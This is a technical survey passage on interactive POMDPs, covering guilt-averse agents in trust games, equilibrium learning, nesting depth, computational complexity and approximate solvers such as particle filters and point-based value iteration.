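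With θ at 1.5, the trust game has three such equilibria. In the first, the trustee shares, α is 1 and the truster goes in. In the second, he would keep the money, α is 0 and she stays out. In the third, he is indifferent between his options and shares with probability 2/3, and she goes in because her expected payoff is 4/3. The finitely nested agents reach the first equilibrium if p is above 2/3 and the second if it is below, so the third is the boundary between them. With reciprocity, α is 2/3 in the only equilibrium where the trustee's plan is also his best response to In, and successive levels alternate between values of α above and below that.

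At low levels, the agents may not be in equilibrium. When p is 0.6 and a level-1 truster meets a level-2 trustee, she goes in and he keeps the money. In equilibrium she would know what he planned, so this outcome can happen only in the third of the three equilibria, and only by chance.

One of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' examples works similarly. A player submits a proposal, which goes at random to one of two reviewers. The first reviewer gets 6c from accepting it and 1 from rejecting it, where c is how likely that reviewer thinks the proposer considers acceptance. The second reviewer always rejects. In equilibrium, the first reviewer accepts with probability 0, 1/3 or 1. If the proposer instead treated this reviewer as a machine that accepts with probability p, c would be p/2, and the reviewer would accept whenever p was above 1/3, so the middle equilibrium is again the boundary. Confidence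 can also be bad for the proposer, who gets 0 in the equilibrium where both reviewers reject and −1 in the one where the first always accepts, because rejection by the second reviewer hurts more when the proposer had higher hopes of acceptance.

Equilibrium analysis can show that cooperation is possible without showing how agents would arrive at it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved that any materially efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if the players are sensitive enough to guilt. In one odd case, the trustee confidently expects the truster to go in and let him keep all 4 units. Staying out would give him only 1, a disappointment of 3, so a truster with a guilt sensitivity above 1/3 goes in and accepts nothing for herself. She expects 0, so he has no reason to feel guilty. Finitely nested agents would reach this outcome only if the assumptions at the bottom of the hierarchy led them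 to it.

Stringhi's trust-game experiment measured the beliefs of both trusters and trustees, so it allows a rough comparison with real players. In a psychological equilibrium, how often trustees share should match both how often trusters expect them to share and what trustees estimate that expectation to be.

| | Control | Treatment with higher payoffs for the truster |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees who shared | 44% | 20% |
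| Trusters' average α | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trustees' average estimate of α | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The three numbers match in the treatment but not in the control, where trusters expected much less sharing than occurred. Trustees guessed what trusters expected more accurately than trusters guessed what trustees would do. An I-POMDP can represent both groups. But averages can match even when individual errors are large, so the match in the treatment doesn't show that each player's beliefs were right.

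### Whether learning leads to equilibrium

Agents that start with wrong beliefs might correct them by playing long enough. As Sandroni (2000) recounts in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian learners in a repeated game eventually play a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs satisfy absolute continuity. This roughly means that no player rules out anything that could happen.

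*On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) extended this kind of result to agents that observe their world imperfectly. If the agents' initial beliefs are compatible with the truth in a similar sense, their behaviour comes close to a subjective equilibrium in finite time and reaches one in the limit.

A subjective equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies interacting learning agents, explains the difference. A Nash equilibrium requires each agent's plan to be the best response to what the others would really do. A subjective equilibrium requires only that each agent's plan is the best response to its own beliefs, and that those beliefs correctly predict what the agent will observe. The beliefs may be wrong about situations that never arise.

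A truster with an α of 0.2 could therefore stay out forever, even if the trustee would have shared every time, because she never sees anything that contradicts her belief. Beliefs about beliefs can also stay wrong even when the agents keep interacting. Suppose a level-0 truster's α is fixed at 0.7, but a trustee with a guilt sensitivity of 1.3 is sure it is 0.9. She goes in every round, as he predicts, and he shares every round. If he knew her real α, he would keep the money, because 1.3 × 0.7 is below 1. Her choices can't correct his mistake, since a truster with either α would go in.

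An agent that cares only about money loses nothing by misjudging j's expectations if it still predicts j's actions correctly. A guilt-averse agent that makes the same mistake calculates the wrong reward, because its reward depends on those expectations. Convergence to a subjective equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee convergence to a psychological equilibrium, which requires the trustee to be right about α.

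The condition on initial beliefs is also hard to meet. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found it difficult to construct initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible with the truth, which made them doubt that equilibria are a good basis for decisions in such settings. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), when agent j's true initial belief was missing from the set that agent i considered possible, i's belief about j disappeared after a few steps and i began to earn negative rewards. A guilt-averse agent in this position would also lose its estimate of what j expected.

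The level-4 trustee in the p = 0.6 column has this problem. He is sure that the truster is at level 3 and will stay out, so if she goes in, Bayes' rule requires him to divide by zero. The original I-POMDP definition lets him consider all levels below his own. If he gives level 1 any positive probability, he can conclude from In that she is at level 1 with an α of 0.6, and he keeps the money.

### Agents without a fixed level

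Removing the limit on nesting would remove the need for an assumption about level 0, but no program can carry out the full calculation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi attribute this to self-reference, because an agent that was optimal against every opponent would have to model opponents that were modelling it. They compare this to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop. They also point out that there are too many possible types to put in a numbered list, as computer programs can be, so many types don't correspond to any computable model.

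MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of AI safety, describes a related difficulty called the grain of truth problem. If an agent lists the policies its opponent might follow, the opponent's best response to that agent may not be on the list. Adding this response changes the agent's behavior, and the opponent's new best response may again be missing. The problem is to find a set of policies that is large enough to be interesting and contains the best responses to agents that consider the whole set.

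Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein developed a formal tool that makes this possible. The tool, called a reflective oracle, is an imaginary device that answers questions about agents that can consult equally powerful devices. Jan Leike led work showing that reflective oracles solve the grain of truth problem. Even then, agents that choose the best action given their beliefs don't generally converge to a Nash equilibrium, but agents that use Thompson sampling do. These agents pick one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is, and act as if it were true. By 2025, researchers had extended the reflective-oracle approach to arbitrary computable games, including games whose rules the players don't know.

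The definition of subjective equilibrium in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has no levels either, because it only compares the histories an agent predicts with those that occur. This isn't enough for a reward that includes guilt, because the guilt term needs a number for what j expects, and an agent can predict j's actions without representing j's expectations.

### Levels fitted to human players

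In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) used I-POMDPs to estimate how deeply people reason in a repeated trust game. They analysed about 195 pairs who played ten rounds. Each round, an investor received 20 units and could send any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. All the investors were healthy, while 55 of the trustees had borderline personality disorder, which often makes relationships unstable.

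Each player in the model has a level, a planning horizon of 0, 2 or 7 steps, and a "guilt" parameter of 0, 0.4 or 1. Levels start at −1, for an agent that doesn't model its partner, so each is one below its equivalent in the original I-POMDP. In the I-POMDP numbering, Hula and colleagues fitted levels 1 and 3 for investors and levels 1 and 2 for trustees.

Despite its name, the guilt parameter measures inequity aversion. It is b in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which measures how much a player dislikes getting more than the other player. The model leaves out the dislike of getting less. A trustee with b at 0.4 who receives 60 units from an investor and returns nothing has a reward of 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 36, whether the investor expected half of it back or nothing. The players use their beliefs to predict what others will do, but their rewards depend only on the payoffs. A good fit is therefore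 evidence that an I-POMDP can describe how people reason about each other, but not that people have belief-dependent rewards.

Hula and colleagues chose this reward partly because many trustees returned an even split in the tenth round, when they could gain nothing more from the investor's goodwill. Simple guilt could also explain those returns if the investors expected an even split. Hula and colleagues don't claim that inequity aversion is the only explanation, and separating it from guilt would require data on what the investors expected as well as on the players' choices.

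In simulations, a level-2 trustee with a moderate b would return more than a fair share at first, to encourage larger investments, and exploit the investor later. This deceived a level-1 investor almost until the end of the game. A level-3 investor became cautious sooner, but only if she planned far enough ahead. When she planned two steps ahead and the trustee planned seven, he exploited her for almost the whole game, even though she was at the higher level.

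On the human data, the model gave the players' actual choices an average probability of about 31%, against 20% for random guessing among five options. Investors who played against anonymous healthy trustees reasoned at higher levels than investors in the other groups. Trustees with borderline personality disorder had lower values of b than the anonymous healthy trustees. In the model, players could learn about their partner's b, but not their partner's level or planning horizon.

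Hula and colleagues could skip every second level. A level-1 trustee thinks that the investor isn't learning and that his choices therefore can't influence hers, so he behaves like a level-0 trustee. An investor gains nothing by modelling him at level 1 rather than level 0. This shortcut would fail if the trustee's reward included simple guilt. A level-1 trustee might then share because he thinks the investor expects it, while a level-0 trustee with the same payoffs would keep the money. A belief-dependent version of the model would have to include the levels they skipped.

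Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, extended the model and applied it to 93 of the pairs. They added level 5 for investors and level 4 for trustees, and found in simulations that still higher levels produced no clearly new behaviour. They also included risk aversion and irritation. The average probability that the model assigned to players' actual choices rose from 27% to 44% for investors and from 32% to 47% for trustees. The full model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices by each player, which the researchers call uncomfortable. It still did better on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

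Irritation comes closer than inequity aversion to a belief-dependent motive. It rises when the partner gives less than the player expected and falls when the partner gives more. An irritated player stops planning, stops caring about fairness and ignores what they have learned about the partner. But irritation changes the player's rule for choosing actions instead of adding a term to the reward. To model it, Hula and colleagues also had to drop the assumption that one agent can't directly change another's model.

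In one simulation, the researchers made a trustee return too little in the second round. A trustee who knew that investors could become irritated noticed the lower investment that followed and restored cooperation by returning more than the investor expected. A trustee who didn't know this let cooperation collapse. But the first trustee was protecting later investments, like a selfish trustee who shares to keep a good reputation.

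### When the other agent reasons more deeply

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a 12-round ultimatum game between agents at different levels. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The paper's levels also start at −1, so the levels here are again one higher.

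The level-1 receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or is a simple profit-seeker who will raise a low offer after a refusal. A level-2 sender can exploit this by starting with a generous offer, which a profit-seeker would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. Refusing a random sender has no benefit, so the receiver accepts everything from then on, even when the offers fall sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so a run of low ones doesn't change the receiver's mind. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

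Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a way to notice that something was wrong without understanding it. The receiver checks whether the pattern of offers is typical of any sender it can model, and whether its total earnings are within the range it would expect from that sender. If no model passes both tests, the receiver refuses all further offers. The sender knows this, so it varies its offers and keeps the receiver's earnings within the expected range, which shrinks the gap between their incomes. But strict tests lead the receiver to reject some senders that really are random, which costs it money.

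A deeper-reasoning agent can also exploit a shallower one through guilt. Suppose a truster can tell the trustee what she expects before he decides. Her α is really 0.6, and his θ is 1.5. If she is honest, Keep is worth 2.2 to him, so he keeps and she gets nothing. If she says she is certain he will share and he believes her, Keep is worth only 1 to him, so he shares and she gets 2.

A level-2 trustee has no reason to suspect the truster of exaggerating her expectations. The most sophisticated truster he can imagine is at level 1 and believes the trustee is at level 0. She would gain nothing by exaggerating, because a level-0 trustee doesn't respond to her expectations. A level-3 trustee can consider a level-2 truster, who knows that a trustee may feel guilty and so has a motive to exaggerate. Level 2 is enough for a trustee to feel guilt towards a truster who learns, but he needs at least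 level 3 if he might meet insincere trusters.

A check like that of Alon and colleagues could protect a level-2 trustee in a repeated game. A truster who learns from experience should become less confident after the trustee keeps the money. If she still claims to be certain, her claims don't fit any truster he can model, and he could stop counting them in his reward. As in the ultimatum game, it is hard to decide how strict the check should be. If it is too strict, the trustee will also stop feeling guilty towards some trusters who mean what they say.

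## How the belief space and the computation grow

An agent needs level 2 to feel guilt towards someone who learns from experience, and level 3 to guard against someone who exaggerates. Computation increases with each extra level, with the length of the interaction, and with each variable that a designer adds to the state for the reward.

### Growth with the level

Agent i has to solve every model of agent j it considers, along with the models of i nested inside them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume at most M models at each level and conclude that solving a level-l I-POMDP is equivalent to solving about Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, this is 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. The table applies the formula to the lowest level at which each motive works when j can revise its expectations.

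| Motive | Minimum level | POMDPs with 4 models per level | POMDPs with 10 models per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, inequity aversion | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple guilt, reciprocity | 2 | 16 | 100 |
| Guilt from blame | 4 | 256 | 10,000 |

The number of POMDPs to solve grows faster with more agents. With three agents, each model contains ten models of each of the other two, so the number is 20^l instead of 10^l. Simple guilt then requires solving 400 POMDPs, and guilt from blame requires 160,000.

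These counts assume that every model has its own list of models below it. If all the models at one level share the same list of ten, a program can solve each of those ten once and reuse the answer. A level-4 agent would then need about 40 solutions instead of 10,000.

Limiting i to M models is a strong assumption. In the tiger game, a level-1 belief is a pair of curves, so a level-2 belief has to assign probabilities to every pair of curves j might hold. If the curves are polynomials, they can have any number of coefficients, so a level-2 belief may need any number of variables. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz proved that any computable belief at level 2 or above leaves some of j's possible beliefs without a probability. A designer therefore has to choose which beliefs i will consider. For simple guilt towards a truster who learns, this problem arises even at the lowest level that works.

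### Growth with time

One model of j turns into several as j acts and observes. Zeng and Doshi (2014) explain in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* that the number of models can grow at each step by a factor of |Aⱼ| × |Ωⱼ|, the number of j's actions times the number of its possible observations. The actions matter because several may be equally good for j, and i then has to allow for each.

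In the two-agent tiger game, j can make six observations, since it hears a growl from the left or right together with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence. If j's model always prescribes a single action, it can become 6 models after one step, 36 after two and 216 after three. If all three actions were tied for best at every step, it could become 5,832 models after three steps.

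The true number may be much smaller, because different observations can lead to the same belief. Suppose j listens three times, ignores creaks and is sure that the tiger has not moved. Then only the number of growls from each side matters, so j's probability for "left" has four possible values: about 0.005, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.995. A program can merge models with identical beliefs and frames without losing anything, whatever i's reward is.

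Agent i's own possible observation histories multiply too. By its third move, i has made two observations and may have any of 36 histories. For each history, it may have to consider 36 versions of every model of j it started with, or 1,296 combinations per starting model.

### Variables added for the reward

Some rewards depend on facts that the interactive state doesn't already contain, and adding variables for those facts can quickly enlarge the state space. In the trust game with a discouraging remark, for example, labelling each truster with her initial expectation raised the number of combinations from 4 to as many as 16.

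*Responding to Sneaky Agents in Multi-agent Domains* (Seymour and Peterson, 2009) is about helping agents cope with partners who cooperate when little is at stake and cheat when the stakes rise. An online seller, for example, might earn good ratings on small sales, then take payment for several expensive items and disappear. Seymour and Peterson gave each agent a rating of its trustworthiness and a set of probabilities for how that rating changes over time.

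The rating affects both rewards and models. A trustworthy agent gets its reward from joint tasks, and a deceitful one from undermining them. Each agent's models of its partner include an estimate of the partner's rating. If the partner acts as predicted, the estimate stays the same. If there are only two ratings, a surprise switches the estimate from one to the other. With more than two, the agent repeats its belief update twice, once assuming the partner is trustworthy and once assuming it is deceitful, and moves the estimate towards the assumption that better predicts what it observed.

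This reward depends on the agent's own disposition, whereas guilt depends on what others expect of the agent. The rating has to be a variable because these agents can become deceitful and later reform. An ordinary I-POMDP could represent a deceitful agent with a different frame, but an agent's frame never changes.

Seymour and Peterson tested the model on a cooperative tiger game. Two agents have to open the prize door together, and each success doubles the prize for the next game. Before each turn they make a non-binding agreement about what to do. One agent can betray the other by opening the tiger's door while its partner tries the prize door. The traitor then gets twice the prize, and the partner gets a penalty. An agent that expects betrayal can reset the prize to its original value. A former traitor can regain trust by opening a door without listening first, which always brings it a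 penalty. Each agent has one of ten possible ratings, which determines how many times in a row it will cooperate before betraying its partner.

The agents played 100 series of 50 games and planned ten games ahead. The table compares the trust model with an ordinary I-POMDP and with a trust vector, a record of past behaviour that gives older events less weight. In the comparison of actions, a rating had a 5% chance of changing.

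| | Trust I-POMDP | Ordinary I-POMDP | Trust vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 79.5% | 70.0% | 73.1% |
| Betraying | 7.4% | 14.6% | 3.1% |
| Regaining trust | 10.1% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Resetting the prize | 3.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| Average reward (trust I-POMDP = 1) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Agents with a trust vector suffered the fewest betrayals, but they were so suspicious that they often reset the prize. The trust I-POMDP earned the most, and its agents still cooperated 74.7% of the time when the chance of a rating changing rose to 20%. But they were slow to notice when a partner had become less trustworthy. For example, if a partner cooperates five times, its limit then drops to three, and it betrays in the sixth game, the victim concludes that the limit is six. The partner can then betray it again in the third game after the reset.

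With two agents and three ratings, this model has 27 times as many states as the same problem without trust. From agent A's point of view, there are three new variables: A's rating, B's rating and B's estimate of A's rating. Each has three values, and 3³ is 27. For n agents and m ratings, Seymour and Peterson give the factor as

m^(n + (n − 1)²)

The first n in the exponent counts the agents' own ratings. The rest counts estimates, since each of the n − 1 other agents has an estimate for every agent but itself. With three agents and three ratings, the factor is 3⁷, or 2,187. With the two agents and ten ratings in the experiment, it is 10³, or 1,000. The game was small enough to solve without approximation. Seymour and Peterson did not report running times, and they left finding the method's limits to future tests on larger problems.

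Simple guilt needs fewer new variables than trust because agent i's guilt sensitivity is fixed and j's belief already includes what j thinks of i. The designer may have to add only one label for each other agent, to record what that agent expected. With three possible labels, the number of states grows by a factor of up to 3 for two agents and 9 for three, compared with 27 and 2,187 for trust. If i's guilt sensitivity could change over time and others had to track it, guilt would require about as much computation as trust.

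### Conflicting claims about complexity

A problem's complexity is how the time or memory needed to solve it grows, in the worst case, with the length of its description. Several claims about the complexity of I-POMDPs seem to conflict, largely because they concern different problems or hold different things fixed.

| Claim | Problem it applies to | What is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE-hard, usually PSPACE-complete | I-POMDPs with a finite horizon | The level and the number of models per level |
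| Undecidable | I-POMDPs with an infinite horizon | The level, which can even be 0 |
| Doubly exponential time (expected but not proved) | I-POMDPs whose level is part of the problem's description | The number of models per level |
| NEXP-complete | Teams that plan jointly, with a horizon no longer than the number of states | The number of agents, if there are at least two |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, though the time needed may still grow exponentially. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and a PSPACE-complete problem is also in PSPACE. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's claim that finite-horizon I-POMDPs are PSPACE-hard comes from ordinary POMDPs, which are the level-0 case. They add that I-POMDPs are usually PSPACE-complete, because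 they are likely to have more states than moves. This analysis treats Mˡ as a constant, and complexity classes ignore constant factors, even though solving 1,000 POMDPs takes far longer than solving one.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's second claim, that the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, means that no program can always determine whether some plan earns more than a given amount. Value iteration can still converge. For a discounted POMDP, a program can calculate the best possible value to within any chosen margin, but if that value is extremely close to the given amount, the program may never tell which is larger.

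The claim about doubly exponential time appears in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021), which cites a 2008 survey of multi-agent planning. In the survey's argument, the level is part of the problem's description and is written in digits. Changing the level from 9 to 99 adds one digit, but with ten models per level it raises the number of POMDPs from 10⁹ to 10⁹⁹. According to the survey, this is the likely worst case, and establishing exact limits would require a formal proof. The argument matters less for a designer who has chosen a motive, because the motive sets the minimum level.

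Seymour and Peterson cite the same survey when they call I-POMDPs NEXP-complete, but the survey describes only decentralized POMDPs that way and I-POMDPs as likely to be at least as hard. In a decentralized POMDP, a team shares one reward and a planner chooses every member's policy in advance. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that these problems are hard for NEXP even with two agents. NEXP is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

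If each agent has three actions, six observations and three moves, its plan has 43 decision points: one for the first move, six for the second and 36 for the third. An I-POMDP agent can predict what j will do, so it can work backwards from the last move and choose the best action at each point separately. A team planner can't do this, because each member's best choice depends on what the other would do after observations that the member can't see. In the worst case, the planner may have to compare whole plans, and each agent has 3⁴³ of them, or about 3 × 10²⁰.

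*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent doesn't know which of several POMDPs it faces, and gives an algorithm that uses polynomial memory. The paper describes the exact complexity as unknown when an opponent also chooses an action each round.

Adding guilt to the reward doesn't change these results, as long as the guilt term is easy to compute. Similarly, the observer-aware models that Miura and Zilberstein study are PSPACE-complete even though their rewards depend on an observer's beliefs.

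### How much of the cost comes from guilt

A guilt term that uses j's current expectation adds no states. The trustee already has to work out α to predict whether the truster will choose In, and calculating his guilt takes only a little more arithmetic.

However, guilt makes the planner keep beliefs that it could otherwise discard. Zeng and Doshi call two models of j behaviourally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour. They proved that i can keep one model from each group of equivalent models, give it the whole group's probability and still find the same solution. For example, in the tiger game with one move left, j listens whenever its probability for "left" is between 0.1 and 0.9, so a continuum of models reduces to three. The proof assumes that j's model matters to i only because it predicts j's actions. This assumption fails with guilt, because i's reward also depends on what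 j expects, and trusters who choose In can differ in what they expect.

Suppose a truster hears nine reports on whether the trustee shared with other people, and then plays the trust game with him once. He doesn't know which of the 512 possible combinations of reports she heard. If she gives every report the same weight, she might set α to (k + 1)/11, where k is the number of reports of him sharing. If she trusts some sources more than others, each combination may give a different α. The table shows how many groups he needs to divide trusters into to calculate his expected reward exactly for any belief he might hold about her.

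| Trustee's reward | Reports with equal weights | Reports with different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | 2 | 2 |
| Money and guilt | 6 | Up to 257 |

With equal weights, α has ten possible values. The five below 0.5 all lead to Out, so he can merge them, but each of the five above 0.5 needs its own group. If the weights differ, there may be 256 values above 0.5, and each additional report nearly doubles that number.

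If he learned nothing more about her before choosing between Share and Keep, he could replace all the groups above 0.5 with their average α, because simple guilt is proportional to α. But if he might later learn something about what she heard, he has to keep the groups separate so that he can update their probabilities.

### Nested beliefs and moral reasoning

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies complexity theory to moral decisions. A problem is usually called tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. Stenseke finds that most problems posed by the major moral theories are intractable, especially if an agent has to find the best possible answer, and concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible.

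With four models and four levels, an agent in an I-POMDP has to solve 256 POMDPs, each of which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Stenseke suggests that agents in such situations give up some optimality for efficiency, for example by assuming that everybody is selfish or that everybody is altruistic. This could also explain why people find it easier to cooperate in small groups of friends, who know more about one another's goals.

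Besides computing time, an agent needs information about other people, as Stenseke shows with the golden rule. Checking two possible actions against five preferences for each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion steps, but that number grows only in proportion to the number of people. Finding out what those preferences are is harder. A guilt-averse agent has a similar problem, because however fast it computes, it still needs evidence about what others expect.

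Stenseke's argument is strongest against an agent that must find the best action in every situation, however complicated. It doesn't show that guilt is impractical in small problems, since a computer could quickly solve 256 POMDPs as simple as the trust game. Stenseke similarly says that worst-case results alone can't show whether a reinforcement learning method is useful in practice.

Agents might also save time by reasoning less deeply. Stenseke cites studies by de Weerd and colleagues in which reasoning above level 2 gave computational agents no notable advantage in games such as rock-paper-scissors. But an agent i with guilt from blame needs a high level to represent j's opinion of what i intended, even if a simpler model would predict j's actions perfectly.

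Assuming that everybody is alike has a similar drawback. With only one model per level, Mˡ is 1 at every level, so the number of POMDPs no longer grows exponentially. But if a trustee with a guilt sensitivity of 1.8 assumes that every truster has an α of 0.7, Keep is always worth 1.48 to him and Share 2. He therefore shares with everyone, as an altruist might, and his guilt no longer depends on what each truster actually expects.

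## Which approximate solvers keep the beliefs the reward needs

Exact solutions are practical only for very small I-POMDPs, so a designer will usually need an approximate solver. Researchers built these solvers to predict agent j's actions, and many of them save computation by discarding anything that doesn't change the prediction. If agent i has a guilt reward, its solver must also keep enough information about j's beliefs to calculate the payoff j expected.

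### What merging models loses

Suppose a trustee with θ = 1.5 thinks the truster's α is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. Trusters of both types choose In, so they are behaviourally equivalent, and a solver that merges equivalent models will treat them as one type. But Keep is worth 2.2 to the trustee if α = 0.6 and 1.6 if α = 0.8, while Share is always worth 2. If he knew the truster's type, he would keep the money in the first case and share it in the second.

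One possible fix is to store the average guilt of each merged class, which is enough if he learns nothing more about her. Here the average guilt from keeping the money is 2.1, so Keep is worth 1.9 and he shares.

The repair can fail if he learns more before he decides. Suppose the truster has read a reference letter about him, and her α is 0.8 if the letter was warm and 0.6 if it was cool. He will see the letter before he chooses. He should share after a warm letter and keep the money after a cool one, for an average reward of 2.1. But if the solver has stored a single average for both types, the letter doesn't change his estimate of his guilt, so he shares in both cases and gets 2.

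A better repair is to store a separate average for each physical state, here one for each letter. Two behaviourally equivalent trusters in the same physical state react the same way to everything that follows, so later observations can't help him tell them apart. The averages therefore stay accurate if the physical state doesn't change. If it does change, the solver also has to store what the state was when it merged the models.

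Even these averages depend on the probability he first gave each type, so a solver can't use them to compute plans for many starting beliefs at once. Merging also saves little if there are too many physical states, as in the earlier example of a truster who hears nine reports about the trustee.

Doshi, Zeng and Chen merge models more loosely in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*. They group models of j that have similar beliefs, which will probably act alike, and keep K representatives at each time step, so the number of models stays constant instead of growing as j acts and observes. They form the groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each model to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. They report that this saved computation and performed well in the tiger problem and in a problem where two agents maintain a machine.

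This approximate method may work better than exact merging for a guilt reward. If every α in a group is within 0.05 of the representative's, replacing the group with its representative changes the guilt of a trustee with θ = 1.5 by at most 0.15. Exact merging can group an α of 0.51 with an α of 1, and the same trustee's guilt differs by 1.47 between the two. Doshi and colleagues bound the error in j's predicted behaviour when there are two agents, but a guilt reward would also need a bound on the error in j's expected payoff.

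### Solvers that track j's beliefs

The interactive particle filter represents i's belief as a set of randomly sampled possibilities, called particles. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz developed it from a standard method for single agents. Each particle contains a physical state and a model of j, including j's belief. If j also models i, j's belief is itself a set of particles.

The program follows the same steps as the exact belief update, but for each particle it samples just one of j's best actions and one new physical state. It still creates a new particle for every observation j might make. At level 1 it calculates j's new beliefs exactly, and at higher levels it runs another particle filter for j. Each new particle's weight is the probability of j's observation multiplied by the probability of i's observation. Finally, the program draws the original number of particles from this larger set,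 with probability proportional to their weights.

In the earlier tiger example, two starting particles would become four after both agents listen, one for each combination of the tiger's position and j's new belief. The final draw reduces them to two again, so some of j's possible beliefs disappear. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz consider all of j's possible observations in each particle. Sampling only one would take less computation, but a small sample may miss the beliefs that follow from unlikely observations. Missing those beliefs would matter for guilt if, for example, a few trusters had unusually high expectations.

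The reward in Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's value calculation depends only on the physical state and the actions, so it has to be changed to include guilt. But each particle already contains j's belief, which lets a program calculate guilt for each particle and take the average.

Computing guilt may require more particles than predicting an action does. When α is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, one particle is enough to predict In, since both types choose it. But if the trustee has only nine particles after she chooses In, there is a 9% chance that two or fewer have an α of 0.8, and he will then wrongly keep the money. With 100 particles, the chance that sampling error makes him keep the money is below 1 in 2,000.

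Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compared the particle filter with a method that divides the belief space into a regular grid. The table shows how long one belief update took in the two-agent tiger problem on a computer with 512 MB of memory.

| Level | Particles or grid points | Particle filter | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.15 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.33 seconds | 1 minute 25 seconds |
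| 2 | 500 | 2 minutes 23 seconds | 34 minutes 40 seconds |
| 2 | 1,000 | 11 minutes 41 seconds | 77 minutes 3 seconds |

Modern computers are much faster, but the increase from one level to the next would still be a problem. With 1,000 particles, an update at level 2 took about 2,100 times as long as one at level 1, because each particle contained another 1,000. Guilt towards a truster who learns from experience requires level 2. A larger problem, in which a drone searches a three-by-three grid for a moving target, has 36 physical states. A level-2 update there took about 11 minutes with only 200 particles, and the grid method couldn't run at that level.

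The particle filter also has an error bound, but only for level 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error in one step is at most 2ε, where

ε = D √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Here N is the number of particles and D is the difference between the highest and lowest total rewards a plan could earn. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many particles. The bound can be very loose. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.9, D is at most 1,100. With 1,000 particles and δ = 0.05, the bound on the total error over three moves is about 392, but the highest and lowest possible total rewards over those moves differ by only 298.

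Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz doubt that a useful bound exists at level 2 and above, because a slight error in i's estimate of j's belief can make i predict the wrong action. If i's reward includes guilt, such errors also change the reward directly.

The particle filter plans from one starting belief, so i must rerun it for each new one. *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs* (Perez Barrenechea, 2007) introduced interactive point-based value iteration, which computes plans for many starting beliefs at once. It begins with a few possible models of j and lists every model that j could have within the planning horizon. For each of i's plans, it stores a value for every combination of a physical state and a model of j.

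To limit the number of plans, the program keeps only those that are best for at least one belief in a chosen set. It adds beliefs to the set as it runs, either by simulating the interaction or by looking for beliefs where the error might be largest. With ten beliefs at each level, a level-2 agent stores about 30 plans. Errors can arise because the stored plans may not be best for beliefs outside the set, and because the program also solves j's models approximately.

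This method suits guilt well, because the value it stores for each model of j can include i's guilt towards that model, as in the earlier example with four types of truster. Perez Barrenechea started with five models of j and found that, in the tiger and machine maintenance problems, the method reached a given level of performance much faster than the particle filter at both level 1 and level 2.

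But the list of j's possible models can grow quickly. In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) tested the method on a game with ten physical states, three actions and eight observations. When i planned two moves ahead, there were 66,110 interactive states, and planning took about three minutes. With three moves there were 1,587,010, and the program ran out of memory after ten hours.

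Nested Monte Carlo tree search avoids listing every model by simulating possible continuations of the game. It spends most of its simulations on the actions that have done best so far. When j acts in a simulation, the program runs another search, one level lower, from j's point of view. In the model that Hula and colleagues fitted to people playing a ten-round trust game, the partner's hidden state includes the history of the game as the partner saw it. A program can therefore work out what the partner would believe at any point.

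To add guilt, the program would calculate what j expected at the relevant moment and subtract i's guilt when the simulated game ends. With θ = 1.5, a simulation that ends in Keep with α = 0.8 would return 1.6. If the program estimates α from j's own search, it must allow for sampling error. When α is near 0.5 and j's search has simulated In 100 times, the typical error in α is about 0.05, which changes the guilt by 0.15.

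### Solvers that leave out j's beliefs

Hoang and Low proposed a faster alternative, I-POMDP Lite, which predicts j's actions as if j could see the physical state perfectly, so i doesn't have to track j's beliefs. The solver first works out what j would do in each physical state. At level 0, j assumes that i acts at random. At higher levels, each agent assumes the other reasons at one of the levels below its own. Agent i then uses these predictions to solve what is almost an ordinary POMDP.

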